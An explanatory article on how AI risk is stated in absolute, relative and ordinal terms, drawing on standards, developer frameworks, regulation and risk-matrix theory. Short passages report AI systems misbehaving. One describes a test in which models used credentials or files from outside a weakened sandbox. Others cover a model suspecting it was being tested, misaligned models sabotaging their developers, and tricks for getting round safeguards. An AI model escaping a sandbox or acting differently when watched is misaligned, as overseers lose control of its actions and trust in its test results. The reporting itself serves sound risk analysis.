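# Absolute, relative and ordinal estimates of risk from AI systems

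## What is an absolute, a relative and an ordinal statement of AI risk?

AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies that build the most capable systems need these estimates to decide whether to train or release a model, and regulators need them to decide what to require of those companies. The estimates come in different forms. One analyst might put the chance of some harm at 1.5 percent a year, another might write that a new model raises that chance by half, and a third might rate the risk "medium". All three may be right about the same risk, but a reader can use each statement for different purposes.

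### Hazard, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures. Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act defines risk the same way, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

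ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any organisation, for example, defines risk more widely as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) preferred the safety definition for the most capable general-purpose systems because they considered protecting human life the main objective there.

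With AI, the hazard is often something the model can do. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software is a hazard even if nobody ever uses it in an attack. The amount of risk also depends on what ISO/IEC group as exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. For this model, these might be how many criminals can get access to it, how often they launch an attack with its help, and whether the victims keep backups. A test of the model's abilities measures the hazard but not these other factors. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for every vessel, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth.

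Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each set of answers makes one row of a table, with a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, and the risk is the whole table. In a sample row from Kaplan's *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), a fire or explosion has a likelihood of 0.01 percent and causes $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. The 1981 paper also includes a last row for "other" scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, and analysts have to give that row a likelihood too.

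Likelihood can be a probability, such as a 1 percent chance, or a frequency, such as three attacks a year. Severity is the size of the harm, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. Damage to privacy or the rule of law has no obvious unit, so Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by how seriously they interfere with people's rights.

### Reference point and scale

Anyone who states a risk makes two separate choices, a reference point and a scale. An absolute statement gives the level of the risk, while a relative statement compares it with a baseline, such as a world without AI or the models already on the market. The scale can be a number, a band such as 1 to 5 percent, or an ordered category such as low, medium or high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these scales quantitative, semi-quantitative and qualitative, respectively.

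A 2025 Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis gives "small" and "bigger than [another] risk" as typical results of a qualitative assessment. Both use words instead of numbers, so they share a scale, but only the second compares the risk with another.

Suppose a country has 200,000 small firms, and criminals there use an AI system to help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Analysts know from older records that about 1 percent of the firms would suffer a successful attack each year without AI. Their best estimate with AI is 1.5 percent, though they would not be surprised by anything from 1.2 to 3 percent.

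| Scale | Absolute | Relative to a world without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A small firm has a 1.5 percent chance of a successful attack this year | The chance is 1.5 times the baseline |
| Band | The chance is between 1.2 and 3 percent | The chance is between 1.2 and 3 times the baseline |
| Ordered category | The risk is medium | AI causes a large increase over the baseline |

An insurer can use the point probability to work out that about 3,000 firms will be hit, set a premium, and compare ransomware with fire or flood. The band allows the same calculations but gives less precise results, here 2,400 to 6,000 firms. It would be enough to show that the risk is under a government limit of 5 percent. It would not show whether the risk is under a limit of 2 percent, and a reader given only the point estimate would not see that uncertainty.

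A developer can use the ratio to see whether the AI system makes things worse, and by what factor. An insurer cannot use it without the baseline, because a factor of 1.5 could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from one in a million to one and a half in a million. A relative statement can also take the form of a difference, here half a percentage point, or 1,000 extra firms a year. This difference is the marginal risk, the quantity to weigh against the benefits of the system or the cost of a safeguard. Anybody who has the baseline level can turn the ratio or the difference into an absolute number. Both depend on the choice of baseline, which is open to dispute.

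Ratings such as "high" and "medium" let a security team with forty risks on its list look at the high ones first. But the steps between categories have no defined size, so nobody can say how many medium risks add up to a high one, or how many firms "medium" stands for. Tables that combine a likelihood category with a severity category add further errors. If the scale defines medium as 1 to 5 percent a year, the category becomes a numerical range, which is enough to answer most of the insurer's questions.

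Government assessments often combine a category with a baseline, as in the bottom right corner of the table. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in January 2024, graded the uplift AI would give to attackers, meaning the increase in what they could do. The grades, from lowest to highest, were minimal, moderate uplift, uplift and significant. For phishing and other ways of tricking people, the report forecast "uplift" for the most capable states and "significant uplift (from low base)" for the least skilled criminals. The grade alone doesn't show the starting level, which the words in brackets add because a novice who improves a great deal may still be less dangerous than an expert who improves a little.

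The agency's follow-up, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), mixes the forms in another way. The agency writes that AI will "almost certainly" make cyber threats more frequent and intense, and it defines "almost certainly" as a fixed range of probabilities. That range measures how sure the analysts are that threats will grow, not how much they will grow.

A single calculation can give both absolute and relative numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models ransomware attacks on small firms using four factors: the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. In the invented country, 50 gangs each making 1,000 attempts a year with a 4 percent success rate would produce the baseline of 2,000 successful attacks. If AI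 let each gang make 1,200 attempts and succeed in 5 percent of them, the total would be 3,000. At $100,000 of damage per successful attack, the yearly loss would rise from $200 million to $300 million, a marginal risk of $100 million a year. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### What an absolute number has to specify

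A probability means little unless its author states the event, population and period it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues use the example of a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40 percent of similar days in the past, or that rain is expected for about 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain by evening is close to certain. Kaplan's 0.01 percent chance of a fire is also ambiguous, because it could be the chance per year or over the whole life of the building.

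With AI the gap between readings can be enormous, because so many people use the same system. Take a harm that has a probability of one in a billion per interaction, in a system that handles ten billion interactions a year. Per interaction the risk looks negligible. Over the year the expected number of harmful events is

10,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 10.

If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event in the year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability of harm per interaction and N is the number of interactions. In this example, it is about 99.995 percent. Harm can therefore be correctly described as "one in a billion" per interaction or "practically certain" over the year, and a company that wants its product to look safe can choose the first description. Gasiola and colleagues call this practice "risk hacking".

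Independence matters for the second figure but not for the first. Suppose the harms come in bursts. In nine years out of ten nothing happens, and in the tenth somebody circulates a trick for getting round the model's safeguards and 100 harmful events follow. The average is still ten a year, or one in a billion per interaction, but the chance of at least one event in a given year is now only 10 percent. An estimate should therefore state whether it is an expected number of events or a probability of at least one.

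The expected number of harmful outputs is easily mistaken for the probability of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query and receives a million queries a day. The paper correctly concludes that the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but a footnote also gives the probability of at least one on a given day as approximately 1, when it is about 63 percent. Multiplying the per-query probability by the number of queries gives a fair approximation of that probability only when the product is well below one.

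Their experiments show how much the choice of event can change a measured result. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to several small language models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent got at least one harmful answer. The statement that this model "answers 1.6 percent of harmful requests" is therefore true for someone who makes each request once.

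Small tests are a poor guide to the yearly figure for the same reason. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In the one-in-a-billion example, a trial of 10,000 interactions would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the harm.

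Older industries include a unit in their risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing, and a British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 per plant-year for the death of a member of the public. Comparing the two requires knowing how many hours the aircraft fly and how many plants there are. Similarly, comparing either with a risk of one in a billion per AI interaction requires knowing the number of interactions.

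### Expected harm

To combine likelihood and severity in one number, analysts usually multiply them for each scenario and add up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

Here p is the probability of a scenario in the chosen period and s is its severity. When a scenario can happen many times in the period, its expected number of occurrences replaces p. TU Delft's engineering textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* points out that the result has a unit. If the harm is in euros and the probability is per year, expected harm is in euros per year.

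In the invented country, 3,000 attacks at $100,000 each give an expected harm of $300 million a year. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that criminals break into software nearly every firm uses and do $300 billion of damage, that adds another $300 million a year, for a total of $600 million. An insurance market can absorb the smaller attacks every year, but the $300 billion loss would probably bankrupt it.

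Kaplan and Garrick objected to "probability times consequence" on these grounds and preferred "probability and consequence". They wanted a curve showing the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. Gasiola and colleagues make a similar criticism of regulation, where a very severe harm can be classed as "minimal risk" if its probability is low enough. Expected harm is still the most convenient way to add up different kinds of scenarios, but reports should also give the probabilities and severities used to calculate it.

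### Chance and lack of knowledge

Estimating the number of victims from the 1.5 percent rate involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, or aleatoric uncertainty, which research cannot remove. Even if the analysts knew the rate exactly, the number of victims would vary from year to year. With 200,000 firms and independent attacks, it would fall between about 2,900 and 3,100 in nineteen years out of twenty. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with better records. The analysts do not know the true rate, which might be 1.2 percent (2,400 victims) or 3 percent (6,000 victims). In this case, the epistemic uncertainty is much larger than the aleatoric.

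Kaplan recommended distinguishing probability from frequency by stating a probability for a frequency. An analyst might be 90 percent confident, for example, that no more than 3 percent of firms will be hit in a year. A one-off event such as a mission to Mars has no frequency to observe, so its probability expresses only how much confidence the evidence justifies. Kaplan and Garrick saw probability as the language for situations in which data are short, so they rejected the common objection that a probability can't be given when there is too little data.

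On this view an absolute estimate depends on the evidence available to the person making it. "Absolute" means only that the estimate has no baseline. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have called reaching into his mailbox perfectly safe, because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Two careful analysts with different evidence can likewise give different absolute estimates of the same AI system.

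### Thresholds

Rules for AI also use different kinds of limits, which Koessler and colleagues distinguish by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at helping somebody acquire a biological weapon, at which the developer has to add safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, so checking a model against it requires a risk estimate. That estimate can be absolute, as with the aviation limit per flight-hour, or relative, as in a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

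## How do AI developers and laws state risk today?

Most leading AI developers set capability thresholds for their models, and when they rate the risk itself, they use words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. American state laws define a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage but do not specify a likelihood, and the European rules let companies express risk in either words or numbers.

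### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an overall rating for each threat it tracks. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four threats. The first is that a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second is that it could help a well-funded team make new ones. The third is that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage the organisation that relies on it. The fourth is that a model could automate research, above all AI research, so fast that nobody can keep up with the consequences. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a risk report that analyses the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, which engineers call residual risk.

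The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It rated the threats as follows.

| Threat | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible | Audits of the model found no dangerous, consistent goals; staff monitor its use inside the company |
| Automated research | Very low | The model handles long software tasks well but is far from replacing researchers |
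| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | The model knows a great deal of biology; filters block dangerous requests and outsiders earn rewards for breaking them |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Anthropic judges that the model could not yet help a well-resourced team |

Most of this evidence is about the hazard and the safeguards. Rating the risk "very low" from this evidence is a judgement, and the table of ratings has no probabilities. The report does include a number in its discussion of how bad sabotage could be. Anthropic gives priority to cases that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by a relative increase of 50 percent or more. That figure does not give the absolute level of risk.

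Anthropic concluded from the ratings that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society. That conclusion is hard to check because the worst weapons in the table could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the expected harm depends on whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the chapter on automated research with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that the chapter did not adequately support its "very low" rating and criticised the rigour of the argument.

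In June 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in its body. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. If the card had used numbers, a mistake such as giving 1 percent in one place and 0.1 percent in another would have been easier to notice, because readers could have compared the figures with the reasoning.

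In August the company raised its rating of the same risk from "very low" to "low" after all, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Anthropic made the change because it had become more uncertain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, according to the September system card for the next version of Mythos. The new rating therefore reflects lower confidence, and may or may not also reflect a higher best guess.

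Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does more than its predecessor to show how it reaches its overall rating. It divides misalignment into kinds and makes a separate claim about each step that could lead to catastrophe. It rates severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", and safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Combining the two ratings requires multiplying probabilities, but the phrases don't specify any. If "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent and "somewhat likely" means 50 to 70 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is between 0.3 and 5 percent. Readers who assume opposite ends of that range may well want different decisions.

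In its August report, Anthropic also revised its February rating after discovering that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The February rating had relied on those filters. Neither rating had a number, so outsiders can't tell how much the missing filters mattered. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that even the revised report rated no threat higher than "low".

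### The rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one of the tests behind this rating. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that is meant to be closed off. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

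These percentages are rates of one kind of bad behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, not estimates of risk. Turning 3.1 percent into a probability of catastrophe would require estimating how often the same temptation arises in real work, how often the escape would go unnoticed, and how often an unnoticed escape would lead to catastrophe.

Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5 "very low" in June and the risk from Mythos 5.2 "low" in November, although the newer model misbehaved about a twelfth as often on this test. The incidents over the summer partly explain the higher rating. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A good test result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test. The better score and the worse rating can both be reasonable,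 because a best guess can improve while the uncertainty around it grows. A single word cannot show both changes, but a range would have.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for misalignment but complained that the ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes". As an example, he cited biology, where teams of specialists worked on hard problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that these results did not cross its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it.

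Anthropic's policy does contain a number for automated research. One way a model can cross the threshold is if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3, and argues that the company cannot confidently deny having reached the threshold. However, METR's figure is for a stronger internal model, and the policy states that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. The dispute is unresolved, but the number makes clear what is in dispute.

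### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models' capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

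In the terms used here, "High" is a grade of hazard, not risk. A model can be rated High in biology while strict filters and vetted access keep the probability of an attack tiny. The framework exists partly to keep that probability low.

The evidence for a grade consists of tests and expert opinion. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, citing expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for precautions but a poor estimate, because it fits both a 5 percent and a 95 percent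 chance that the model has the capability. It also doesn't indicate how likely anyone is to be harmed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, with exploratory levels for misalignment. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company ties these levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defines neither "heightened" nor "severe". Besides testing the model, the company considers information that does not come from the model, such as its own progress in speeding up AI research. Most companies do less of this, although the same model can become more dangerous as the world around it changes. But Google DeepMind assigns no probability to any level, and it declines to set a criterion of acceptable risk for misalignment on the grounds that those levels are only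 illustrative.

### Twelve frameworks against one benchmark

Stelling and colleagues are mostly from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0 percent on a criterion for not mentioning it, 10 percent for barely acknowledging it, 50 percent for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100 percent for an exemplary treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

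The criteria on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, produced some of the lowest marks. Meta did best with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Almost all the others were below 10. The marks came from three kinds of requirement:

- *A tolerance in words for every area of risk.* Eight of the twelve scored 25 percent or more. Meta reached 75 by listing outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50 for a limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but it had set none for loss of control over an AI system.
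- *A tolerance that combines severity with probability.* Nobody scored above 10 percent. OpenAI got its 10 for defining severe harm in numbers, though without saying what probability of it would be acceptable. Meta got the same for hoping that research would improve the quantification of risks.
- *A documented way of arriving at the tolerance*, with outside advice and reasons for departing from industry norms. Nearly every score was zero.

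To score higher, a company would have had to state a limit for each of its areas of risk, such as "we accept at most a 0.1 percent chance a year that our models contribute to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths" (an invented figure), and explain where the limit came from. The researchers also wanted measurable targets for safeguards, for example that attempts to get round a model's refusals succeed less than 1 percent of the time. None of the companies specified such a target or published severity and probability scores for its risk models. Cohere does rate the likelihood and severity of some harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score, but neither connects these ratings to an explicit chain of events.

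A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, with 75 percent on governance but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. One suggested explanation is that companies can copy the use of committees and auditors from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be developed.

The scores warrant some caution. The researchers marked only written commitments, not system cards or internal practice, so a careful company with a terse framework scores badly. They had also helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, and Murray is an author of the ransomware model in the previous section, so the benchmark comes from people who already favoured numerical risk estimates. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the risk reports. The newer version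 would probably score better on explanation. On probability, it still requires only a "strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and it doesn't define what increase is significant.

### The European Union

The AI Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, but it mostly relies on categories chosen by legislators rather than on calculating that risk. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and requires suppliers of these systems to manage risk, keep records and arrange human oversight. For some other systems, including chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places few obligations on the rest.

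The EU AI Act classifies a hiring tool as high-risk because hiring is on its list of high-risk uses, even if the tool's maker can show that it almost never treats anybody unfairly. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it gives no figure for "significant" and never exempts a system that profiles people. This approach is predictable, because a supplier can look up its system's category without estimating anything and can't use an optimistic number to avoid it.

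The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. It presumes that a model trained above a compute threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has capabilities serious enough to create "systemic risk". Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that companies that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets its criteria.

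The Code requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, and it accepts qualitative, semi-quantitative or quantitative estimates. For example, a company can give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix in words that pairs a probability of "unlikely" with an impact of "high", or a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

If one developer submits "moderate" and another submits "1 to 5 percent, €1 billion to €10 billion", the AI Office can't tell which model is riskier. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The levels they use must be measurable, but the Code lets them define those levels by what a model can do, without a probability of harm. The European Commission can enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or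 €15 million, whichever is higher, but the start of enforcement did not add a numerical limit on risk to the Act.

### The United States

The main US federal reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and states that the framework does not prescribe a level of tolerance. Companies, sector regulators and lawmakers have to set that level.

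Laws in California and New York set numerical thresholds for harm but describe its likelihood only in words. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought the text closer to California's.

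| Document | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | Words only |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None given |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | None given |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
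| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" |

Courts in other fields have worked out case by case what words like "foreseeable" and "unreasonable" mean, but there are hardly any cases about catastrophes from AI. A developer that puts the chance of 50 deaths at one in 10,000 a year might call the risk immaterial, while a prosecutor might consider it very material for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and neither statute settles which of them is right.

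The severity thresholds also differ so much that the same word covers different events. An attack that kills 60 people could be catastrophic under California's definition and fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses the statutory definition in separate compliance documents, so its "low" rating is not an estimate of catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

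SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies wrote such frameworks before there was a law, and those frameworks contained no probabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules.

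### Why developers avoid numbers

The reason developers give most often is that the subject is too new. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in 2024 of "the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). Airlines and nuclear operators learned from accidents over decades, but an AI developer has to set its limits before the first relevant accident, and for a model that may not exist yet.

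Some companies also say that the tools for assessing risk are immature. Anthropic says in its policy that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a threshold has been passed, so it asks for arguments that experts can examine. Cohere left some risks out of its framework because it considered studies of their likelihood methodologically weak. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that ruling out dangerous research abilities in Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It wrote there in 2024 that quantitative predictions, at least of how fast capabilities grow, might become necessary. Anthropic also writes there that the new risk reports "quantify risk", but they rate it in words, from "very low" to "low".

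These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure but weaker reasons to prefer a word, because anyone who writes "very low but not negligible" has already judged the likelihood from the same thin evidence and has just not said how large the guess is. Companies may also prefer words because they want to avoid liability, which Stelling and colleagues observe may come with detailed commitments. Under a law that fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, a regulator could hold a company to a limit of 0.1 percent a year far more easily than to a promise to keep the risk low.

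## What goes wrong when risks are sorted into ordered categories?

Ratings such as "low" often come from a risk matrix, a table with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. An analyst finds the row and column that fit a risk and reads the rating from the cell where they meet. The matrix's designers choose the cell colours beforehand, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Armies, hospitals, water utilities and oil companies use the method. Oil companies' matrices most often have five rows and five columns, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a magazine summary of research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel.

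A company might use this small matrix for the losses it could suffer in a year:

| | Loss up to $100 million | Loss over $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 10 percent | Medium | High |
| Chance up to 10 percent | Low | Medium |

Suppose the company faces a 9 percent chance of losing $90 million and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $110 million. The first risk falls just under both cut-offs and is rated low. The second passes the cut-off for severity and is rated medium. But the expected loss from the low-rated risk is $8.1 million (0.09 × $90 million), about 74 times the $110,000 expected loss from the medium-rated one (0.001 × $110 million). A company that addresses its highest-rated risks first would spend its money on the risk with the smaller expected loss.

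Giving extra weight to large losses can justify ranking a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance, but it doesn't justify the matrix's ranking here, because the two losses are nearly the same size. To put the 0.1 percent risk first, the company would have to believe that losing $110 million is more than 90 times as bad as losing $90 million.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an older example based on a risk matrix from a US military standard. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category. The matrix rates the small leak "medium", because each spill is negligible, and the large one "high". But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week, compared with ten from the large one. An analyst who treated the small spills as one continuous leak would have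 rated it correctly, so the rating depends on what counts as an event. The rating of an AI harm likewise depends on whether analysts measure it per interaction or per year.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox worked out how far a matrix can agree with the numbers behind it. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, treated the size of a risk as its likelihood multiplied by its severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, puts both on scales from 0 to 1 and sets out three conditions:

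- *Weak consistency.* Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. Yellow cells may overlap with either.
- *Betweenness.* A small rise in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red without passing through another colour.
- *Consistent colouring.* Risks of equal size get the same colour. No matrix can manage this completely, so Cox required it only for red and green.

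Consistent colouring fails because the table's cells are rectangular. A likelihood of 0.2 with a severity of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.16, and so do 0.4 with 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.2. On a graph, these equal risks lie on a downward-sloping curve, which the cell borders cannot follow because they are all horizontal or vertical.

Weak consistency requires every red risk to be larger than every green one, so a red cell and a green cell can't share an edge. If they did, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would run through both cells. Some risks in the green cell would lie above the curve and some in the red cell would lie below it, so those green risks would be larger than those red ones.

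A red cell also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column. The curve for a risk of 0.01 passes through the green cell in the bottom left corner (a likelihood and severity of 0.1), the far end of the bottom row (a likelihood of 0.01 and a severity of 1) and the top of the left column. A red cell in either place would therefore contain risks smaller than some green ones. This means a matrix needs at least three colours. The company's two-by-two matrix fails the betweenness condition because a risk can pass from its low cell to its high cell through the corner where they touch.

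With three colours, only one pattern for a three-by-three matrix satisfies all the conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three are yellow. A four-by-four matrix also has one permitted pattern, and Krisper gives two for a five-by-five matrix. Few designers seem to know about these restrictions. According to JPT, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 oil-industry papers that recommended matrices and found inconsistent colouring in most of them.

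Even the permitted pattern can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, because Cox's conditions guarantee the correct order only between red and green cells. If both scales of the three-by-three matrix are divided into equal thirds, a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.95 fall in a green cell, with a risk of about 0.30. A likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 fall in a yellow cell, with a risk of about 0.12. The green risk is about two and a half times as large as the yellow one.

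### Range compression and reversed rankings

Cox found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 percent. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. In an example from JPT, every loss above $20 million counts as "catastrophic", so a loss just above $20 million gets the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost through the Macondo well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Similarly, an AI severity scale with a top step of "more than 1,000 deaths" would give the same rating to an attack that kills 1,001 people and a pandemic that kills ten million.

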